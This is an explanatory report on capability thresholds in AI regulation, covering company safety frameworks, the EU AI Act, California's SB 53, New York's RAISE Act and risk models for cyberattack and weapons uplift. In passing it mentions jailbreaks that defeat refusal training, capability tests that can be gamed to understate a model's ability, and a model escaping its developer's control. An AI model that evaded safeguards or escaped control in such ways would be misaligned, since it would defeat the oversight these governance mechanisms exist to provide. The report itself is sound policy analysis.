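# Capability thresholds in AI regulation, and why governments tend to wait for a dangerous capability to appear

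## What a capability threshold is and what it is meant to trigger

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) system at which specified safeguards or rules must apply. For example, the system might be able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, or to find and exploit software flaws without human help. Developers and governments write these thresholds mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because new dangerous abilities are likely to appear there first. Once a model reaches the threshold, its developer must take extra measures, such as strengthening the model's protection against misuse or holding back its release.

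AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has valuable civilian uses as well as military or criminal ones. A model that helps chemists design medicines may also help a terrorist design a toxin. Heavily restricting every model would forfeit much of the benefit, so a threshold applies heavy restrictions only to the models that need them. The trigger for a rule or duty is the event or measurement that brings it into force. For a capability threshold, the trigger is usually a capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do a specified dangerous task.

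### Compute, capability and risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, separate thresholds by what they measure and by the job each can do.

A compute threshold uses the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that go into training a model as a proxy for its capability, since larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order of 2023, no longer in force, imposed reporting duties above 10²⁶. A developer can work out the figure before training starts, but it is only loosely linked to danger. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that better algorithms can produce a risky model with less computation.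 A compute threshold may therefore miss small dangerous models and include large harmless ones.

A risk threshold sets how much expected harm is acceptable, whatever capability causes it. Older industries use such thresholds widely. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. These figures rest on accident records and a good understanding of how systems fail, both of which are limited for frontier AI.

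The three kinds of threshold would apply under different conditions to a chatbot that might help someone make a biological weapon. A compute threshold would apply if training the chatbot took more than, say, 10²⁶ operations, regardless of its ability in biology. A capability threshold would apply if tests showed that the chatbot could guide a novice through making the weapon. A risk threshold would apply if releasing the chatbot raised the probability of a successful attack by more than an agreed amount.

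The risk a model adds depends on outside safeguards as well as on its capability. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people a year attempt a biological attack and that a model raises each one's chance of success from 1% to 10%. A model's uplift is how much it raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other tools. Here, the uplift increases the expected number of successful attacks from 0.1 a year to 1. If DNA suppliers screened their orders so well that each person's chance stayed at 1% even with the model's help, the same model would add nothing to the risk.

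Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the best in principle but the least usable in practice, because nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. They recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models for scrutiny and capability as the main trigger for safeguards, with risk thresholds helping to decide where to set the capability thresholds. Developers mostly do the same, and capability thresholds are the most common type in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie thresholds to safeguards.

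### A worked example: advice on weapons

The fullest account of how a threshold should work is Karnofsky's (2024) *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. Karnofsky helped develop the idea, is married to the president of the AI developer Anthropic, and through her has a financial stake in both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. An if-then commitment is a promise or rule, made in advance, that if a model can do X, measures Y must be in place. If the measures aren't ready in time, the developer delays the model.

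Karnofsky calls the capability in the "if" part a tripwire. His main example is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. According to his notes, the person probably has a college education, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise in the field. A substantial chance might be anything above 10%. He doesn't set a level for catastrophic damage, but offers the Covid-19 pandemic, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point.

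In the ideal test, researchers would recruit determined, reasonably talented people without relevant training, give them basic equipment and access to the model, and ask them to make and release the weapon. A control group would have search engines and textbooks but no model. Nobody can run this test, since success would mean a real attack. A feasible substitute is to have participants carry out comparably difficult laboratory steps with a harmless organism, but this is slow and expensive. Researchers can also have a human expert play the part of a future model and advise participants by text message. This doesn't measure an actual model, but it shows which steps beginners fail at, and researchers can use the transcripts to write questions for automated tests. Most evaluations in 2024 were simpler and tested whether a model could answer questions about chemistry and biology.

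A model that does badly on easy tests of this sort is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be near it. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high either. For such cases, Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practicably run. One example is having the model guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task that is as difficult as making the weapon. If the model passes, no better test remains, and he argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous capability.

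Test results can mislead in other ways. A model may fail because the testers prompted it poorly or gave it too few tools, and it may pass because it memorised similar problems during training. Developers can allow for some of this error with a buffer, requiring safeguards once tests suggest that the model is near the threshold.

The "then" part of Karnofsky's example has two requirements. First, the developer may offer the model to users only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the dangerous advice. Training the model to refuse is not enough by itself, because users find jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that defeat the refusals. A developer might also monitor requests automatically and then hire a "red team" to attack the combined defenses. Second, the developer must store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where a terrorist group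 would be very unlikely to get them. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusal training. This is also a reason not to publish the weights of a model with this capability, though Karnofsky treats the question as open, given how much good openly available models can do.

If the developer cannot meet these requirements, it must not deploy or even store the model. In practice, the developer would probably have to pause further development when warning signs appear, before the model reaches the tripwire. Pausing would be expensive, and Karnofsky thought voluntary promises were unlikely to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He accepted that early commitments might include an escape clause, releasing a developer if a rival without such commitments came close to building something more capable. He wrote that the system would eventually need regulation, outside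 auditors and probably international coordination.

His follow-up paper lists six candidate tripwires: weapons advice to amateurs, help to state weapons programmes, cheap mass persuasion, two kinds of cyberattack capability, and the automation of AI research. To qualify, a threat should carry a non-trivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion, and should call for safeguards that are hard to build. If an easy measure would remove the danger, developers should adopt it now, since an elaborate commitment about the future would add little.

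When Karnofsky wrote, he judged that even the best models were not close to the weapons tripwire, but that judgement was soon out of date. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, records that several companies released models with extra safeguards during 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons.

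### From company policies to the Seoul summit

The idea is recent. In 2023 Karnofsky worked on it with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic announced the first policy of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024.

Governments took up the idea of thresholds at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to voluntary commitments, recorded in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, to check how close its models were to them, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep the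 risk below the threshold. Companies could define the thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors, provided that someone could assess whether a model had crossed them. Their home governments were to have a say "as appropriate".

The governments promised less than the companies, 20 of which have signed their own commitments by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's count. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union agreed to develop proposals for shared thresholds and discuss them before the next summit, in Paris, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. By that summit, in February 2025, the focus had shifted. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that speakers there talked more about AI's benefits than its harms.

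Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would also prompt governments to act. When a model reached one, the company would apply its own safeguards and use the evidence to press for wider rules. In February 2026 it reported that this had largely not happened, and that government engagement was not arising "organically" as models crossed thresholds. Anthropic was explaining why it had just restructured its own commitments, so it had a reason to stress the inaction of others. In the same statement, it credited California, New York and the EU with starting to require published safety frameworks, but that requirement is much weaker than a rule that takes effect when a model becomes dangerous.

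### When a government can act

A government can act on a dangerous AI capability after a forecast that the capability is coming, after a test shows that it has arrived, or after it has caused harm.

The case for acting on forecasts is that waiting for a dangerous capability to appear may be too late. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need to know when to restrain development before catastrophically dangerous systems exist, and before systems that can automate AI research. But forecasts are a poor guide. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that expert estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. It also notes that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations failed to anticipate the spread by people without symptoms that defined Covid-19.

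Test results are a more reliable basis for policy. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. The study recommends that governments base security policy mainly on demonstrated capabilities, but build the means of testing early, on the assumption that the shorter timelines are right.

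Harm sways opinion the most. A disaster can become a focusing event, a sudden event that draws public and political attention to a problem. Writers on AI often call this a "warning shot". Such an event may open a policy window, a short period when a major policy change is politically possible.

This report examines the claim that governments usually act only after a demonstration, meaning a test, release or incident that makes a dangerous capability visible to them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) makes the stronger claim that governments have historically adapted to technological change after a catastrophe. Its examples are American: the Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress created after a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon; the Dodd-Frank financial reforms, which followed the Great Recession; and Operation Warp Speed, the Covid-19 vaccine programme, which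 began two months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Three chosen cases cannot establish what governments usually do, and a search that starts from disasters will miss laws passed early enough to prevent one. The vaccine programme also fits the claim awkwardly, because nobody could have developed a vaccine against that particular virus before it appeared.

If the claim is even roughly right, thresholds have a clear appeal. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which measures taken early on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared. An if-then commitment avoids part of this dilemma because people decide what to do while the danger is still a forecast, but act only if testing finds the capability. Someone who expects the capability next year and someone who thinks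 it will never appear can accept the same rule, since the doubter expects to pay for little beyond the testing. Deciding early also guards against motivated reasoning. A company with a finished model and waiting customers has strong reasons to find the risk acceptable, as Koessler and colleagues observe, and a limit set beforehand makes that harder.

The remedy depends on lead time, the time between a warning and the danger becoming real. If a safeguard takes two years to build and the warning comes six months ahead, there will be eighteen months of exposure even if the test detects the threshold perfectly. The remedy also depends on people agreeing that a model has crossed the line. Mengesha and colleagues warn that such disputes can block action altogether, and that a state must know well in advance who will act, and with what authority and resources.

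Several kinds of evidence help show whether governments wait for a dangerous capability to appear before acting, and whether thresholds would change that. Policy texts, risk models and model tests show how thresholds work in practice. Political theory and studies of voters and legislators suggest reasons for delay. The histories of other dual-use technologies and of numerical triggers in other fields can be compared with what governments had done about AI by December 2026.

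## How thresholds are written in company policies and laws

AI developers write most capability thresholds themselves. Laws in the European Union, California and New York determine which developers must have a policy on catastrophic risk, but each developer still decides how capable a model must be before safeguards apply. In aviation or nuclear power, a regulator would make that kind of decision.

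### The thresholds of three leading developers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was still applying the old thresholds in September, when it judged in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the highest threshold for cyberattack. The Google DeepMind wording comes from version 3.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) compared that version with the other two companies' policies.

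The table paraphrases the thresholds and marks each one as describing an ability, a pace of progress or added harm.

| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 3.4) | Ability: can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Ability: can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon. | None | Ability: could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). Pace: AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. |
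| OpenAI (version 2) | High, ability: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. Critical, ability: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a threat without human help. | High, ability: removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Critical, ability: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal. | High, ability: is worth as much to each OpenAI researcher as a strong mid-career engineer. Critical, ability: works as a superhuman research scientist. Critical, pace: a generation of progress takes one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. |
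| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Added harm: helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. | Added harm: helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. | Pace: use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Ability: can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. |

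On biology, Anthropic's lower threshold and OpenAI's High threshold describe nearly the same person, someone with some technical education but no expertise in weapons. Karnofsky's example uses a similar amateur, but neither company has adopted figures like those he suggested for the amateur's budget, time and chance of success. "Significantly help" might mean raising the chance of success from 1% to 2%, or from 1% to 30%, so two careful evaluators could disagree about the same test result. Anthropic's upper threshold is more exact, describing a team that might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The weapon must be able to do at least as much harm as Covid-19.

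Any claim about how much a model helps also needs a baseline. OpenAI compares its model with the tools of 2021, and the baseline for Anthropic's upper threshold is a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. Fixing the year keeps the threshold from shifting as new models are released. If developers instead compared each new model with whatever was already on sale, one company could release a dangerous model, and a second could then release an equally dangerous one and argue that it added almost nothing.

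Meta's 2025 policy called for stopping development only if a model reached the top level, meaning it could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). If a model gave significant uplift short of that, Meta would withhold it but could keep developing it.

The thresholds for automated AI research involve the most arithmetic. Anthropic defines a doubling of the pace of progress as one year bringing as much progress as two years would at the old rate. If developers triple the computation they use each year, and better algorithms triple what they get out of each operation, their effective computation grows ninefold a year. At double that pace, it would grow 81-fold a year (9 × 9), not 18-fold. The baseline is the fastest progress sustained over at least three model generations without much contribution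 from AI. Growth that comes from hiring people or buying chips doesn't count.

Anthropic's first wording, in version 3.0, could mean either a doubling of progress or a doubling of researchers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant progress. The two can differ greatly, since doubling research effort need not double the results. OpenAI's figure is a fivefold pace, which on the same illustrative numbers would mean growth of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, if it lasted a whole year. AI progress could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold and remain well short of the pace in OpenAI's.

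Anthropic also counts a doubling that it only expects. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that this let the company declare in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, while stating that its newest released model had not. A few days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research.

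The gap in the cyber column predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. The earlier policy described models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, but left the threshold undecided. Anterola and colleagues point out that version 3.0 dropped the category without setting a threshold. However, Anthropic sorts its models into tiers for cyber offence in a separate document, which it wrote to comply with California's law.

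OpenAI has a similar pair of documents. It moved persuasion out of its voluntary policy in 2025, but its compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, includes tiers for "harmful manipulation". When OpenAI published that document in May 2026, it called the voluntary policy the foundation of its approach (OpenAI 2026). The most likely reason for the extra categories is that California's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks and the EU's code of practice includes manipulation. If so, legislators got both companies to write tiers for dangers that their voluntary policies had left out.

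Policies also differ in what they require when a model reaches a threshold. At OpenAI, a model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability needs them during development too. Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. At the threshold for automated research, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that not even a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to meet this standard itself. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development as needed.

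### Why a model can cross one line and not another

OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattack and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same danger, but Anterola and colleagues note that a model can meet OpenAI's without meeting Google's. OpenAI's evaluators only need to find out whether the model can do certain things, such as break into a reasonably well-defended network from start to finish. Google's evaluators must also estimate how much damage would result, compared with a world without generative AI. That depends on how many people would use the model for attacks, how often they would succeed, and how much damage each successful attack would do.

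A model that breaks into such networks in testing has High capability by OpenAI's definition, however it is released. If its developer gives it only to forty security firms, checks their staff and logs everything they do, the expected harm from its release may be close to zero. The expected harm could be enormous if the developer instead opened the same model to the public with weak filters.

Conversely, a model can increase the damage from attacks without being able to run one by itself, and someone looking only for full automation might miss this. Suppose that criminals make 10,000 serious attacks on hospitals each year, that 2% succeed and that each success costs $1 million. A model that raises the success rate to 4% adds 200 successful attacks and $200 million of damage.

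Added harm is difficult to use as a trigger because nobody can yet estimate it reliably, a problem that Koessler and colleagues also identified with risk thresholds. The reasoning can also become circular. A developer that assumes its safeguards will work may conclude that the model adds little harm and stays below the threshold, when the threshold was supposed to determine whether those safeguards were needed. The developer therefore has to estimate the harm without safeguards first. An ability threshold avoids this, but it imposes expensive protections on some models that would have done no damage.

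### How complete the policies are

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI. By METR's count, as reported by Anterola and colleagues, nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Nine specify how often the company must evaluate its models, and all twelve include some accountability mechanism. Three policies therefore lack the thresholds that are supposed to trigger the other measures. METR counted only whether a policy had any thresholds, which is an easy standard to meet, and it used a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

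In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, published a stricter comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It graded twelve policies against 65 weighted criteria taken from older high-risk industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking.

By the graders' standard, a company should first state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It should then write if-then commitments with both the "if" and the "then" in measurable terms, and use risk modelling to show why the promised protection is enough. The graders also checked whether the company searched for risks that nobody had yet listed, put a named executive in charge of risk, and had an internal audit.

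Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and several relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit. Companies qualified their most important decisions, including whether to pause development, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate".

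These grades are based on a demanding standard. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Siméon Campos, one of the graders, was also the lead author of the framework that supplied the criteria, so a company that managed risk well in some other way might have scored badly. Their best answer to this objection is that a company matching the strongest of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The immaturity of the science therefore explains only part of the vagueness.

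Several companies also measure their own risk against their competitors'. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry, as each company justifies relaxing its standards by pointing to a competitor that has just done so. Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum for cyberattack and automated research, which would make this harder.

### Legal triggers in Europe and the United States

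*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company policies as a foundation for the laws that followed in California, New York and the EU. Legislators kept the idea of a written safety policy but used different triggers from those in the company policies.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a capability trigger. Under the Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, and may argue that the model lacks such capabilities despite the amount of computation used to train it.

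The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It may consider the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. The law presumes that a model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the market. None of these criteria is a specific dangerous ability, such as giving advice on weapons. They identify models that are unusually advanced or widely used, on the assumption that dangerous models will be among them.

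Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them with fines from August 2026. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice that uses capability thresholds. Signatories must define tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier that their model has not yet reached.

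President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, which allowed for the possibility that a small specialist model could help someone design a pathogen. Companies training models above either threshold had to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of their safety tests. The order did not give officials the power to stop a release. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025.

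California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the state doesn't set the thresholds. According to Anthropic's endorsement of the bill, they must also publish a report before deploying a powerful new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

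New York's RAISE Act is now close to the Californian law. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a different coverage test, based partly on training cost. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that introduced the $500 million revenue test. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. No equivalent federal law was in force when the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed OpenAI's June 2026 proposal to write the state rules into federal law.

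Both states define catastrophic risk by the harm a model could materially contribute to, which must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer's computation and revenue determine whether it must plan for these risks, and its duties begin before any harm occurs. In California, the harm must also come from a single incident and from a listed kind of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. If a model helped criminals commit a thousand separate frauds costing $2 million each, the damage would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the $1 billion threshold.

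These laws are evidence against the simplest version of the claim that governments wait for a dangerous capability to appear. SB 53 can apply to a developer before its model has shown any dangerous ability, although acting this early mainly gets the state documents.

### Computation, capability or company size

Legislatures have to tell companies in advance whether a law applies to them, which is difficult with a capability threshold because a developer can't test a model it hasn't yet trained. The developer can, however, estimate the computation from its plans. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, because each token requires about six operations per parameter. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This is nearly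 four times the European compute threshold and less than half of California's.

The number is also comparatively easy to verify, because an inspector can check a company's figure against its chips, electricity use and cloud-computing bills. Capability tests are easier to influence. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold can give its model weak prompts and poor tools, then report that it failed. When legislators drafted these laws, few governments had both the skill and the access to repeat such tests. A mistake in coverage also does limited damage when the main consequence is paperwork, because a company will accept having to report on a harmless model far more readily than a ban on selling it.

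Developers, by contrast, have the model and can test it, and the safeguards they are deciding on may drive away customers. They therefore have good reason to want a trigger that exempts large but harmless models.

The main argument against compute thresholds is that they become outdated. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, well below the threshold in SB 53. Developers can reduce the computation further through distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's answers. Lowering the threshold to keep pace would cover more and more ordinary models that pose no special danger.

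Thresholds based on training computation also leave out the computation used to run a model. Developers can improve a model's results by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. If a model finds a working exploit in 1% of independent attempts, a hundred attempts give it a 63% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Those attempts take a hundred times as much computation as one, but the training figure used in the legal threshold doesn't change. A capability evaluation can account for this if the testers use as much computation as a real attacker would.

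In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should regulate the largest AI developers as organisations, perhaps identifying them by how much they spend on AI research and development. They think much of the risk comes from how well a company guards its model weights, what it does with unreleased systems, and how its staff make decisions, none of which the properties of a single model capture. Bank regulators similarly supervise a bank as a whole as well as its individual loans. A trigger based on spending would still work if training methods changed, because the companies at the frontier would still be spending heavily, and it would exempt university laboratories and small start-ups.

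This proposal could miss dangerous models built by small firms. If the cost of a given capability keeps falling, a small firm may eventually be able to build a model that was dangerous when a large company built it three years earlier. The measure of company size also matters. SB 53 is already a hybrid that uses computation to identify frontier developers and revenue to identify the large ones, which have heavier duties. Its revenue test would exempt a laboratory from those duties if it had raised billions from investors but had nothing yet to sell, while a spending test would cover it.

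On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed that leading developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds, according to the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна (RBC-Ukraine). The proposal uses perplexity as the nearest thing to an IQ score for a model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Unlike training computation, perplexity would reflect improvements in algorithms. But it depends on which text the testers choose and how the model divides words into tokens, and a model's general skill at prediction is only weak evidence of whether it can help someone make a weapon. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests. The first safeguard it would require is proof that developers can monitor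 what their systems do.

### Whether anyone obeys

These documents don't show whether a company follows them. Stelling and colleagues list this as a limit of their grades, since a company may do more or less than it has written down. The companies have published little evidence of compliance, and it is all self-reported. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy required. The company judged the resulting risk minimal, then rewrote the policy to be more flexible.

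Anthropic now plans to commission an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its procedures. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation, and if a developer has promised only to "consider" a pause, it will be hard to show that it broke that promise.

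## Where to set the line: risk models and expert surveys

Developers seldom explain why a capability threshold sits at one level and not slightly higher or lower. To justify the level, someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable and then estimate how capable a model must be to cause more than that. Researchers have tried this for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and have used a different method for automated AI research.

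### From acceptable harm to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues break the task into three steps. A regulator or company first sets a risk threshold, such as the largest acceptable increase in the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Analysts then build a risk model, which traces the pathways from an AI capability to that harm and estimates how likely each one is. Finally, they find the level of ability at which the estimated risk exceeds the risk threshold, and that level becomes the capability threshold. After that, developers only have to test each new model's ability.

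The first step is a value judgement, and regulators in older industries have reached very different ones. Under British rules on transporting dangerous substances, the probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable if it is above one in 10,000 a year. Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels set the limit for such an accident at one in a billion a year, which is 100,000 times stricter. In the Dutch nuclear industry, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely.

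A risk limit is also hard to interpret unless it states what it covers. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers at a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total allowed risk barely changed, though the new limit looks about three times as high. For AI, a limit that counts only harm within twelve months would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to build.

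AI developers have mostly skipped this step. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability for it. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 10% for stating risk tolerance in numbers. OpenAI's dollar figure is more than a hundred times the $1 billion figure in the California and New York laws.

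Koessler and colleagues would use the result only as a guide because the estimates are so unreliable. A company can also underestimate its risk even when the limit is set in advance. Splitting an attack into stages and having a different person assess each one partly addresses this problem, because it makes it harder for any one assessor to steer the overall risk estimate.

### A worked example

Anterola and colleagues turn the second and third steps into arithmetic. For each type of attack, the expected harm in a year is the number of attempts (N), times the probability that an attempt succeeds (P), times the harm per success (h). They add this up over all the pathways and subtract the same sum for a world without AI:

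Added harm = Σ (N × P × h, with AI) − Σ (N × P × h, without AI)

Suppose the only pathway is ransomware attacks on companies. Without AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the expected harm is $20 million. With AI, they make 1,500 attempts and 4% succeed, so the expected harm is $60 million. AI adds $40 million a year, half from the 500 extra attempts and half from the higher success rate on the original 1,000.

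The added harm also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply it by a scaling factor, which is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's servers. They apply the factor only to the added $40 million, not the whole $60 million, because how the developer releases its model doesn't affect attacks that would happen without AI.

The table applies their factors for ransomware gangs to the invented example, assuming a regulator will accept up to $25 million of added harm a year.

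| Release | Factor | Added harm per year | Success rate at which added harm reaches $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2 | $80 million | 2.2% |
| Public access | 1 | $40 million | 3.0% |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.55 | $22 million | 4.4% |
| Vetted customers only | 0.009 | $0.36 million | None |

The last column shows the capability threshold implied by the regulator's limit if the number of attempts stays at 1,500. With public access, the threshold is the ability to raise criminals' success rate to 3%. If the developer publishes the weights, the threshold is lower. With vetted customers, the added harm would stay below the limit even if every attempt succeeded.

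The developer still has to know what test score corresponds to a 3% success rate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the source of the six-step method Anterola and colleagues follow, relies largely on expert judgement for this. Experts estimate how each probability in the attack would change as a model's benchmark scores rise, and a computer simulation combines their estimates and their uncertainty.

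### Cyberattack

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI does $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this damage among ten pathways, from phishing to national-scale sabotage, and estimate how much Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, would add if the public had access to it. For phishing, for example, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI and 20% more with it. If 12% of those 16 million extra attempts succeed and each success does $10,000 of damage, the added harm is $19.2 billion.

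The ten pathways together add $67.9 billion in harm a year. The total ranges from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion across the confidence interval of the starting estimate. On the central estimate, publishing the model's weights would double the added harm, and restricting the model to vetted customers would cut it to about $0.3 billion.

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with the $1 billion figure in the state laws, although California's figure applies to a single incident and theirs adds up millions of mostly small crimes over a year. To get below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access. They don't show that any real vetting scheme achieves this, and their favourable result for vetted customers rests on scaling factors that they guessed.

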